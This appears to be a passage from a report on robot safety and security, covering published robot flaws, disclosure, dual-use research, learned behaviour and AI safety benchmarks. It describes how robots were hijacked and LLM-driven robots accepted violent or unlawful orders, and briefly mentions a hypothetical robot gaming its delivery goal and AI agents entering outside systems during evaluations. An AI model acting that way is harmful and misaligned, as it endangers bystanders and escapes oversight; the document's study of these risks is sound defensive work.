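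Security specialists study who might attack robots and what they could do. Oruma (2022) reviewed 21 studies of social robots in public spaces to identify possible attackers, their motives and the likely effects. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the group's first analysis found that an attacker could use 897 of 1,134 flaws over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware. Among 255 flaws specific to robots, the group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety. These counts cover only flaws that researchers have looked for and published, and don't measure how often anyone attacks a robot.

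A robot's weakest point may lie outside the robot itself. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target login details, cloud services and update channels. An attack on one component can also cascade through the others. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, criticise earlier studies of humanoids for overlooking this and examining only single threats.

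### What each protection does

The most reliable measure is to leave out the network connection, as Purrble's makers did. Robots that need a connection use several measures, which protect different people.

Authentication means checking who is giving an order before carrying it out. It protects the owner and everyone within the robot's reach. The powered exoskeleton that IOActive tested had no authentication and accepted 177 commands, including ones to its motors, from strangers up to 70 metres away, possibly while someone was wearing it. A system must also check what an identified sender is allowed to command. Each Shark vacuum had a certificate that proved its identity, but the system did not limit which other vacuums the certificate's holder could command.

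Encryption stops outsiders without the key from reading what a robot sees and hears, but as with the talking toys, it doesn't protect people from the companies meant to receive the data. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, describes a 2025 study led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, which found that Unitree's G1 sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. Responding to a separate discovery, Unitree says in Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw* that its robots work offline by default and, once a user connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. The two accounts roughly match on what data leaves the robot but differ on whether the owner knowingly allowed it, which encryption cannot ensure.

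A signed update carries cryptographic proof that it comes from the maker and that nobody has altered it. Signing helps protect owners and bystanders from malicious updates, which can stay on a robot even after a restart. The exoskeleton's updates had only a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage to a file but doesn't stop attackers, who can alter the file and work out a new checksum. Unitree's updates had a different weakness. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1442*, an outsider could alter them and the robots would still accept them. The problem seemed to affect all the company's current products in February 2026.

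Separating a robot's safety functions from its networked ones helps protect people nearby even if all other defenses fail. If a separate controller with no network connection enforces the limits on speed and force, an intruder can still steer the robot into someone but can't make it exceed those limits. Many robots lack this separation, and *Robot hazards* notes that the internal networks linking sensors and motors often don't have even a simple authentication check. Separation is harder in a humanoid, whose safe stop may depend on the same computer that an intruder controls, and it doesn't protect privacy on any robot.

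Finally, a maker needs a way for outsiders to report flaws. This protects every owner of the model, including those who have never heard of the flaw. Hypershell, the exoskeleton's maker, told the researchers that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". In 2017, IOActive reported flaws to six makers. Four replied, and two of them promised repairs that never came. IOActive sells security assessments, so it has a reason to make security look poor, but an outright refusal to accept reports is hard to excuse.

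### The Unitree G1 flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU robot, a separate model from the plain G1. Each flaw gave an intruder complete control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. One required access to the robot's network, and the other could be attacked starting from within Bluetooth range.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme on what an intruder could do with that control, including spying through the cameras and microphones, tampering with how the robot perceives and moves, switching off its collision detection, and walking it off the premises. The collision detection matters most for safety, since Fraunhofer IPA had measured forces of more than 500 N from a G1 that had not been hijacked.

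The Bluetooth attack depended on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a valid Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the missing check in July, before Laflamme published. It paid him $5,000 for the two flaws (Modern Robotics & A.I. put his total at $6,700). Laflamme praised the company's security team.

The flaws in the robot itself remained. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that no accessible guidance from Unitree confirmed which software version repaired either one. In August it was also unconfirmed whether other Unitree models shared the flaws. The new check closed the route that Laflamme had demonstrated, but somebody who already held a robot's key could still use it. On 1 September, Unitree released new firmware that reportedly blocks the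 attack. By early December Laflamme had not checked the firmware himself, and Modern Robotics & A.I. called the problem "largely" fixed. That seems fair, though an owner might want independent confirmation.

Laflamme showed that one hijacked G1 could pass the attack on to another. He tested this with two robots in one room, which proves that the attack can spread but not how far it would get in a warehouse. The cloud fix also stopped that version of the attack. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier flaw from 2025, found by Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, that could spread in the same way among four Unitree models.

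Unitree handled Laflamme's report much better than the earlier ones. Makris had complained of bad experiences communicating with the company, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*, and Mayoral-Vilches's team had received an initial reply and then silence. A year later, Unitree repaired its cloud service within about two months of Laflamme's report. One good case doesn't prove a lasting change, but it shows that a robot maker can run a working process for handling reports.

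Researchers who study humanoid safety have given hacking and misuse less attention than collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concentrated on physical safety, while cybersecurity, standards and social questions came up less often. Security researchers may publish some of their work where a review of safety engineering would miss it, and the number of papers on a risk does not measure its size. Still, an engineer who learns the subject from this literature could become an expert on compliant joints without considering that someone else might take control of the robot.

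### Keeping intruders out and letting rescuers in

A robot that obeys only its authorised operator will ignore a passer-by trying to free someone from under it. Security and safety conflict here because a rescuer, like an intruder, may not have the password.

Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, has published three flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. Anyone on the robot's internal wireless network could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. An attacker on the local network could also shut out the real operator and prevent them from taking back control. INCIBE reported no solution when it published the flaws, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

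The obvious compromise is to let anyone beside the robot stop it without a password, using a big button on its body that a remote attacker can't press. Restarting the robot, or stopping it by radio, would require authentication. Rescuers may also need a way to push a stopped arm aside by hand.

Letting anyone stop a robot works only if stopping is safe. IOActive found that a stranger could switch off the suction of a window-cleaning robot while it was working. This is a kind of stop command, and it could drop the robot on people below. A balancing humanoid could fall on the person who stops it unless engineers have given it a safe way to stop. How many malicious stops a hospital should tolerate so that any visitor can stop a robot depends on what the robots are carrying.

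### Updating a robot that has passed its tests

Security experts advise installing updates immediately, but an update changes the combination of hardware and software that safety engineers tested. If the new software takes a tenth of a second longer to react, a robot arm moving at 0.63 m/s travels about 6 cm further before it begins to stop, and the stopping distances measured in the old tests are wrong.

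In 2026, customers of Universal Robots, which makes collaborative arms, had to decide how to handle a security flaw in the arm's controller. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports that the flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, could let an outsider on the same network take over the controller. The company released a fix and urged everyone to install it. A factory that has to repeat its safety tests before using the new software can meanwhile run the old software, run the new software untested, or leave the robot off. The first two choices put workers at risk, while the third costs the owner money. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to whoever is responsible for the production target.

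A fourth choice is often to cut off access to the flaw while testing the update. An attacker could use this flaw only if a certain network service was switched on and reachable, so a factory could block access to that service during testing. American authorities knew of no attacks using the flaw at the time, which also made a short delay easier to justify. In the long run, putting the stopping function in its own controller also helps, because engineers can update the networked part without changing that function and have much less to retest.

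For home robots, automatic repair is clearly better, because hardly any owners could test a vacuum cleaner's software. Shark made its repair in the cloud in July 2026, and owners didn't have to do anything. However, automatic repair also makes it possible for a maker to break hundreds of thousands of machines overnight.

### When to publish a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw can tell the maker, the public or both. Publishing the flaw lets owners disconnect their robots and puts pressure on the maker, but it also shows attackers where to look. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) treats timely and open disclosure as an ethical duty to robot users. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* says makers and researchers must both act responsibly, and commits the company to a 90-day disclosure deadline for new flaws.

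Without a deadline for publishing a flaw, a maker can delay the repair indefinitely. One of the flaws that IOActive reported in 2017 took more than a year to repair. A deadline that ignores how long the repair takes can also hurt owners, because robot software is slow to fix. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, about half of the robot flaws (127 of 255) had a confirmed repair, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Laflamme found the cloud flaw in May and published about three months later, five days before the new firmware came out. Waiting another week might have been better for owners, although the cloud repair had already blocked the attack he demonstrated.

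Keeping a robot's security flaws secret delays attackers less than it used to. IOActive reports that an AI tool, guided by people, found 38 flaws in three consumer robots, given only each product's name and access to the machine. If outsiders can rediscover a flaw that easily, secrecy mainly prevents owners from learning about it.

A sensible rule is for researchers to tell owners early that a flaw exists and what they can do about it, but to withhold the technical details until most owners have been able to install a repair. Exceptions are needed when a maker ignores the researcher's warnings, but even then the researcher is deciding on behalf of bystanders who will never read a security notice.

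### Misuse by the rightful owner

All these measures keep the owner in control, so they don't protect against an owner who misuses the robot. An owner can use a robot with strong encryption and authentication to spy on his family, and nobody else can turn it off.

The first EPSRC principle is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interest of national security". *Autonomous Visual Navigation A Biologically Inspired Approach* (2022) includes Brains on Board's response to the principles. The project, which aims to control drones with systems based on bee brains, promises to work towards uses such as farming and search and rescue, with close human supervision, a manual off switch and cryptography against hackers. These are good answers for the project's own drones, but they don't cover what someone else might do with a published method for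 steering a drone by sight.

This technology is "dual-use", meaning that its purpose is good, or at least harmless, but people can also use it to cause harm its developers never intended. Export officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military uses. The exception for national security makes it harder to distinguish acceptable use from misuse, because every army claims that exception.

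### Open research and the proposal of 2026

Righetti and Boulanin (2026) offer the most detailed plan for this problem in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* They observe that Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free flight-control program, and that the Islamic State has used commercial drones and open software for attacks. They add that military use is not necessarily misuse. Many people would defend Ukraine's drones and condemn the Islamic State's, though the technology is similar.

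Biologists and nuclear physicists have rules about what they may research and publish, while roboticists have very little guidance. Righetti and Boulanin propose four kinds of action:

- Education: universities should teach dual-use risks and cybersecurity inside core robotics courses, for example while students design a system, instead of leaving them to a separate ethics class.
- Incentives for risk assessment: funders could demand an assessment, journals could treat a serious one as a scientific contribution, and professional societies could give awards.
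- Moderated release: conferences and paper archives could screen high-risk work, and anyone who wants certain code or data could have to prove their identity and state their purpose, as customers of gene-synthesis companies do.
- Red lines: roboticists could agree on uses they will not support and write them into licences, so that developers could cut off or sue people who break the terms.

The plan depends on judging how likely misuse is, and Righetti and Boulanin admit that this is hard. Work on robot swarms is more useful to an attacker than work on surgical robots, and a finished program is more useful than a theoretical paper. The likelihood of misuse also depends on who can get hold of the work and how much skill they need to adapt it. For fundamental research, it may be impossible to foresee the uses.

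Their example of a risk matrix shows how inconsistent the ratings can be. It scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. An unlikely but very severe misuse scores 3, which the grid labels "medium" and the key below it labels "low". Under the plan, medium-risk work would face some screening and low-risk work none, so the label determines whether there is any screening for the kind of misuse people worry about most.

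Righetti and Boulanin themselves think that indiscriminate closure would be very damaging, because free papers, software and designs let people check each other's results and enter the field without much money. One example is LeRobot, an open software library for teaching robots. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that its users have shared more than 58,000 datasets, and that work which once needed a company's private infrastructure now runs on a mid-range workstation. The same library had a critical flaw, made public in April 2026, that could let an intruder command a robot's joints. By early June its developers had written a fix but not yet included it in a stable release. Because the code is open, outsiders could see both the flaw and the fix, which helps owners and attackers alike.

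Access checks also tend to stop the wrong people. A student who isn't at a well-known university may fail an identity check, while an armed group can buy a drone in a shop and find an old copy of the software. Righetti and Boulanin also worry that companies or governments could use screening as an excuse to close off research. They propose treating openness as a matter of degree. Developers can release work in stages, remove dangerous details or offer a version with fewer functions, and low-risk work would need no screening.

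Of the four parts, education and incentives seem worth doing whatever one thinks of the rest, because they cost little and leave other options open. Moderated release is plausible for software that is nearly ready to use as a weapon and that attackers can't easily get elsewhere. There may be little such software, but somebody would have to collect real cases of misuse to find out, as Righetti and Boulanin also recommend.

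Red lines need agreement and enforcement. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other companies have called for regulation on arming general-purpose robots. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and agreed on some general principles in 2019, but they remain widely divided. One sanction that Righetti and Boulanin suggest is refusing software updates to people who break the terms. Because the offender keeps the robot, this would leave people near it exposed to any flaws the next update would have repaired.

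## Risk when a machine's behaviour is learned

A robot that keeps learning while it works can change its behaviour without anyone changing its software, so a factory that retests it only after updates can miss those changes. Even a robot that stopped learning before deployment is hard to assess, because nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation.

The parcel conveyor's designer decided how the belt would move, so an assessor could go through the conveyor's functions and ask how each might hurt someone. The developers of a trained system choose a learning method and a set of examples, and a program then adjusts many internal values until the outputs fit the examples. The developers have to test the system to find out how it behaves, and they can test only a sample of the situations it will meet. An assessor can still ask "what if", but often can't find the answer by reading the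 design.

### An early warning

In the 2006 roboethics roadmap, Veruggio already warned that as robots that learn from experience become more autonomous, they could behave in ways their own designers cannot predict. The roadmap lists unpredictability among the problems of humanoids, household robots and teams of robots, and for household robots it names machine learning as the cause. Its remedies are not well developed. For household robots it recommends updating safety and security standards, but it does not suggest how a standard could deal with behaviour that nobody can predict.

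Guglielmo Tamburrini, one of the roadmap's contributors, examined the problem more closely later that year in *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006). He and Marino note that buyers would like a robot's manual to guarantee that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions, but they doubt that the maker of a learning robot can give such a guarantee.

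The best theoretical hope for such a guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A problem is learnable in this sense if a program that receives random examples, and uses a reasonable amount of computing, will very probably arrive at a rule that is very nearly right. The statistical rule that set an upper limit on the trolleys' injuries to patients shows what kind of assurance this offers. Suppose a robot's rule for recognising people is wrong in a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it gets through m random test cases without a mistake is

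(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−εm)

A robot with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random tests without a mistake. So if a robot passes all 3,000, an engineer can be fairly confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Marino and Tamburrini give several reasons why this is not a guarantee. PAC learning assumes that the examples come from a fixed distribution, and 3,000 pictures of adults in daylight are poor evidence about a child at dusk. The theory also limits how often the rule is wrong but not how bad the mistakes are. A robot that overlooks one person in 1,000 might overlook only people in wheelchairs.

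They also cite a proof that some simple-looking rules are not PAC-learnable, such as "A and B, or else C and D" with any number of conditions on each side. This is a weaker reason for doubt than they suggest. The proof relies on a widely believed conjecture about computing and assumes that the learner must express its answer in the same form as the rule. A learner that may use a different form can succeed.

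Developers usually train a system on some of their data and test it on the rest. A system can do well on both parts and still fail in use because it may have overfitted, learning quirks of the data instead of the rule its developers wanted. If every photograph of a nurse was taken in the same corridor, for example, the system may have learned to recognise the corridor, and testing it on more photographs from that corridor won't reveal the mistake. Trusting the test therefore means assuming that the data are representative, which the test cannot confirm. Marino and Tamburrini quote one experiment in which overfitting lowered the accuracy of a learning method by 10–25% on most problems.

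Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, call this epistemic risk, the risk that comes from the limits of what people know about a machine. They argue that successful learning always depends on background hypotheses, which remain conjectures. They want research into how to anticipate harmful errors and cope with them selectively. One way to be selective is to make a person detector oversensitive. It will sometimes stop the robot for a shadow, which is annoying, but it will miss fewer people.

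### Who answers for behaviour that nobody predicted

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As Marino and Tamburrini present his argument, people are responsible only for what they control, and programmers, makers and users do not fully control a learning robot because they cannot predict what it will do. He concludes that nobody is responsible for any damage the robot causes.

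Marino and Tamburrini reply that some kinds of responsibility do not require control. Parents are sometimes responsible for damage their children cause, and owners for damage their pets cause, although they do not control everything the child or pet does. Producers are responsible for harm to consumers partly because they expect to profit from the product. In such cases people decide which kinds of damage society can tolerate and how to distribute compensation, without first finding someone to blame.

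This reply deals well with compensation. Marino and Tamburrini accept that there may still be nobody who is morally responsible, but they may be conceding more than they need to. A maker who sells a robot to a children's ward, knowing they can't predict its behaviour, has full control over that decision and can be blamed for it even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident.

### Three kinds of learning

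The 2016 edition of BS 8611 has a subsection on learning robots. According to Stahl, it sorts their learning into three stages by how autonomous the robot is: learning about the environment, learning to perform better and learning a strategy. It also identifies an extra ethical hazard, that any learning robot can come to perform differently from otherwise identical robots.

How much this matters depends on what the robot learns. The invented hospital's delivery robots could go wrong in a different way at each stage:

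- Environment: a robot maps the corridors while one ward is closed for repairs, and later drives through that ward as if it were still empty.
- Performance: a robot learns to save time by braking later at corners. Its task is the same, but the stopping distances measured in its safety tests are now wrong.
- Strategy: a robot learns that people jump aside if it doesn't slow down, so it stops slowing down. No engineer chose this behaviour, and in the delivery statistics it looks like an improvement.

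A bad map is fairly easy to find and correct. The change of strategy is the most worrying, because the robot frightens patients more as it gets better at achieving the goal it was given.

Learning also makes it harder to judge a group of robots by testing one. Robots that leave the factory identical may behave differently after a year, so testing one reveals less about the rest. One solution is to let the robots collect data but not change their own driving. Engineers then retrain the software in a laboratory, test it and send the same version to every robot. The hospital loses some local adaptation but can test its robots as a group. It could reasonably let the robots update their own maps, as long as they cannot change their limits on speed and stopping distance.

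### Limiting where the machine works

If nobody can list everything a learned system might do, it helps to limit the situations it has to handle. Developers of self-driving vehicles describe these limits in an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A car might be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in snow.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes using such domains for AI in general. Older methods for hardware rely on measured rates of random failure, such as how often a valve sticks. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and recur under the same conditions. Machine learning adds a difficulty because the design determines how the system learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf compares the task to aviation, where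 authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A general-purpose AI model would need a separate assessment for each intended use.

The assessor describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could arise), protected characteristics such as race or age, and the organisation's assets. Considering these together is meant to reveal hazards that a general audit would miss. The table shows the main fields of one of Khlaaf's entries next to an invented entry for the hospital.

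| Field | Khlaaf's skin-cancer classifier | An invented delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training of the model | Training of the model |
| Hazard | The data do not properly represent some groups | The images include few children |
| Trigger | Somebody uses it on non-white skin | A child visits a patient |
| Application | Human health | Hospital deliveries |
| Vector | Training data | Training data |
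| Protected characteristic | Race | Age |
| Possible effect | It misses a cancer | The robot fails to slow down |
| Risk index | 2B (critical and probable) | For the hospital to judge |
| Mitigation | Left blank | More images of children, and a scanner that stops the robot for any obstacle |

The invented hazard has a basis in fact. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin.

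More images should make the detector miss fewer children, but the hospital has to run new tests to find out how many fewer. The scanner reacts to anything solid in the robot's path, so it doesn't need to recognise a child, and engineers can test it by ordinary methods. Khlaaf wants the assessor to recalculate the risk index after each mitigation and to continue until no undesirable risk remains.

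The index is less exact than it looks, because the "B" in 2B stands for "probable" and Khlaaf treats estimating such probabilities as an open problem that the framework does not solve. The framework is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for ranking them, much like the assessment of RoboTed.

Khlaaf says that a defined domain helps people understand when a system might leave its safe limits, but gives no procedure for what should happen then. Suppose the hospital has approved its robots for dry corridors with normal lighting, and a power cut leaves only the emergency lights. The cameras may still work well enough, but nobody has tested them in these conditions. The robot needs a way to notice the change, and a cheap light sensor can do that here. It also needs a safe response, such as moving slowly to the wall and calling a porter. If it stops in the middle of the corridor, it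 may block the beds during an evacuation. The hospital also has to decide who may put the robot back into service.

Other limits are much harder for a machine to detect. A maker might specify that the robot is only for patients who understand what it is, but no sensor can reliably tell whether a patient who has just woken from an anaesthetic understands. Staff would have to enforce that limit. A narrow domain makes the maker's safety claim easier to defend, but it can also shift work and blame onto nurses. Whether that is fair is a moral question, even if the domain is defined in a technical document.

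### Robots that take orders in ordinary language

A domain is hardest to define for a robot that accepts any request its user can put into words. In many such robots, a large language model breaks a task into steps, and a vision-language-action model uses camera images to turn each step into movements.

Azeem and colleagues tested several highly rated language models on tasks that researchers had proposed for robots, including home assistance, rescue, and deciding how close to stand to someone. The models labelled people described as "mute" or "gypsy" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied" or "European". When the testers worded instructions freely, the models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, such as an instruction to take away someone's mobility aid. Every model failed, and Azeem and colleagues hold that a system that fails a safety evaluation should stay out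 of use until somebody has found and dealt with the causes.

A robot that takes away a walking frame on request does what its user intended. Khlaaf warns that a system is not necessarily safe because it does what was intended, since safety concerns harm to others, including harm that results from the intent itself. A robot that follows orders correctly can therefore be more dangerous than one that often misunderstands them.

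These tests examined the text that models produced. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, a series of standard tests of robot models' judgement, have gradually moved towards testing what a robot sees and does. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They also had AI models write "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language that tell a robot what to avoid. Unlike Asimov's laws, these rules come from many examples of undesirable situations, and a program then amends them to improve their benchmark results.

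The second version is more demanding. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used AI models to turn American hospital reports of injuries into written scenarios and short, realistic videos. Five people judged each scenario and video, and the researchers discarded those on which the judges disagreed too much. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to name the likely injury, its severity, and the effect of a proposed action. A separate set of images tested whether models could account for a robot's physical limits. A model might be told that each of the robot's arms can carry 10 kg, and then have to point only at objects the robot could safely lift.

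The models dated from around September 2025:

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
| Judge an action's effect on the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
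| Point only at permitted objects | 164 images | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were much better at recognising danger in a written description than at judging what to do about it. They also did worse with videos than with text. The gap between text and video in recognising risks was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison may favour Gemini somewhat, because Google's models generated the scenarios and the videos.

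Some of the scores need to be compared with a baseline. In 193 of the 287 videos there was no realistic injury, so a model that always answered "no risk" would be right 67% of the time on that question. For the effect of an action, always choosing the most common answer would score 38%. The 74% result is well above that, but not high enough to be reassuring. The timing result is also less precise than it looks, because the researchers kept a video if the judges' answers had a standard deviation below one second. In some videos, the judges may have differed from each other by about as much as Gemini differed from them.

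Giving models more computing time to reason generally reduced violations of the robot's limits, especially in smaller models. Jindal and colleagues also trained one of Google's robot models on just 200 further examples, in which it first listed every object and marked each as allowed or forbidden. It then had the lowest violation rate of all the models tested. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of rooms and objects because the training examples were made in the same way as the test.

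### What a written test leaves out

Whoever writes a scenario has already done part of the robot's work by choosing which details to include. A description of a child with a pill in his mouth mentions the child and the pill but leaves out the television, the toys and the dog. In a real living room, a robot has to spot the pill by itself, perhaps behind the child's hand. The lower scores on videos suggest that this step accounts for much of the difficulty.

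Response time also matters for a robot, though it doesn't on a written test. A robot walking at 1 m/s covers 75 cm in three quarters of a second. Models fast enough to run on board a robot are usually smaller, and in most of these tests the smaller models did worse than the large ones. A maker who advertises a large model's score but installs a small model would be misleading buyers.

A robot can make the correct decision and still carry it out badly. It may choose to put the kettle down and then drop it, or decide to stop and fall over. The benchmark score of 92.3% can't be used to calculate how many people a household robot will injure in a year, because the test scenarios were chosen for being dangerous and the robot will spend most of its day among harmless objects. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases, which a robot in a home would meet often.

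Jindal and colleagues hope that such work will help AI systems meet the standards for safety functions, which classify how reliable a function has to be, but the gap is still wide. Even the lowest level in one of these standards, IEC 61508, allows a function that is needed only occasionally to fail in fewer than one in ten of the cases where it is needed. Violating a limit on a test image isn't the same as failing in that sense, but a violation rate of 38.6% gives little reason to rely on a model's judgement as the main safeguard.

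### Results from 2026

In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with a new family of robot models. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the model that plans a task refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether the task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. This is closer to how a robot works, because the model must supervise a task as well as answer questions about one.

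Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the planning model Google's safest and report that it halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. This shows that the model can stop a robot, but a safety engineer would also need to know how often it fails to. On a test of finding the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size is tolerable when pouring coffee but probably too large when a robot's hand is moving towards someone's face.

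The accompanying model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users from relying on the company's robot models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. The company also claims better safety scores, which is consistent with the ban because a model can improve a lot and still not be good enough for such work. But the ban is hard to apply to a humanoid, since even the small G1 hits hard enough that a malfunction could injure someone in almost any room with people in it.

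*LEASH* (November 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a more recent set of safety tests for robots that a general-purpose AI model directs through a whole task. Across six models from several sources, the harm rate ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%. The choice of model therefore makes a very large difference, but even the lowest rate is too high for a robot to work unsupervised around people.

*LEASH* proposes a separate safety layer that can be added to nearly any such robot. The layer checks the task, each action and each irreversible operation against the current camera images, whereas existing safeguards mainly check text. Checking the images is sensible because "pour the water" is harmless over a glass but dangerous over a power socket. However, if the layer and the robot rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can mislead both. The layer also does not replace a simple controller that limits speed and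 force regardless of the models' output.

### Safeguards that depend on what a system can do

Developers of AI systems without bodies also have to test their systems to find out what they can do. Some developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance. If tests show that a system has reached one, the developer must apply stricter security measures before releasing it, or sometimes before continuing to develop it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework, and that the company would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported.

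An operating domain limits where a system may work, while a capability threshold requires extra protection based on what the system could do if it were misused or went wrong. This lets the developer add protection before an accident. But the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and bears the cost of delay, so it has a reason to find that a system falls just below the threshold. Testing can itself be hazardous. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered the computer systems of outside organisations during their developers' evaluations.

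A hospital could apply the same idea to its robots by requiring a new risk assessment for any update that enables a robot to open doors or lift a patient. The assessment would be required even if nobody plans to use the new function, because a robot that can open doors might, for example, open the medicine store.

### How much testing is enough

Tests cost money, take time, and sometimes require access to a company's secrets. Since August 2025, European law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much evaluation a regulator can fairly demand in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Mougan and Morlock work at the European AI Office, though the article gives their personal views.

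Under European law, a measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question, which it does by being realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous enough. It is necessary if no other evaluation would be equally effective with less burden, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

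To reconcile proportionality with precaution, Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. Their example is the risk that a criminal uses AI to find unknown flaws in software. In the cheapest of three tests, the model receives strong hints about where the flaw is. If it still can't find the flaw, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and the regulator may not need the costlier tests. If it succeeds, that is only a weak sign of danger, because a real attacker wouldn't have the hints. The evaluators then continue testing until they have enough confidence in their estimate.

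A robot model that fails to recognise danger in a written scenario is probably unsafe, whereas a model that fails to find a software flaw is probably harmless in that respect. Evaluators can therefore use a written test to reject a robot with little effort, but never to approve one. A robot that passes must still be tested with videos, in simulation and in an empty wing before it meets a patient.

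Mougan and colleagues also want regulators to weigh the burden against the size and capacity of the provider. This is reasonable for a small software company whose product could do little damage. It is harder to defend for robots, because a small company's robot can break a patient's hip as easily as a large company's. A small maker would do better to build a robot that needs less testing. A light, slow robot that carries linen along one corridor at night requires far less evidence than a humanoid that will do whatever a visitor asks.

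## Where ethical argument ends and technical proof begins

A test can show that a hospital's linen robot needs 30 cm to stop, but it can't show that patients should have to share a corridor with it. A hospital that confuses the technical question with the ethical one may pay for more brake tests when patients want to know why nobody consulted them.

### Dividing by subject or by level

One way to separate ethical argument from technical proof is by subject. BS 8611, a guide to ethics, leaves physical safety to the existing safety standards and covers the other ethical hazards, such as deception and loss of privacy. A toymaker who needs to know how strong a battery case must be would therefore look in a safety standard.

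Dividing ethical questions from technical ones by subject makes safety look purely technical. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, object that engineers often think of ethics as an addition to safety, when safety is part of ethics because avoiding harm is an ethical concern. The division can also hide moral choices inside technical standards, such as ISO's choice of whose pain threshold limits a robot arm's force.

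The line can also be drawn within each subject, so that ethics sets the claim and the tolerable limits, and engineering shows that the machine meets them. For example, people decide how many battery fires they will tolerate and who may see a robot's recordings, and engineers show that fires will be rarer than that and that nobody else can open the files. This seems a better division because ethicists must state limits that can be tested, and engineers must test those limits instead of more convenient ones. But it works only if people can write the limits down before the engineers need them.

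### When nobody can finish the specification

Burton, Habli and colleagues, who come from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, doubt that anyone can do this for autonomous systems. Their paper *Mind the Gaps* (2019) describes three gaps.

The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what they specify. It arises because the surroundings are too complicated and changeable to describe in full, the system itself is complex, and it takes over decisions that used to depend on human judgement. For example, a driver who finds an obstacle in the lane may cross a solid line to get round it, although traffic law forbids this. A self-driving car that never crosses the line will block the road and may get hit from behind. An engineer who writes "the car shall obey traffic law" into the specification has therefore made a moral choice, perhaps without noticing.

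Developers who use machine learning still have to show that what a program learned matches what people wanted. Burton and colleagues describe a system that gives an object in one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign.

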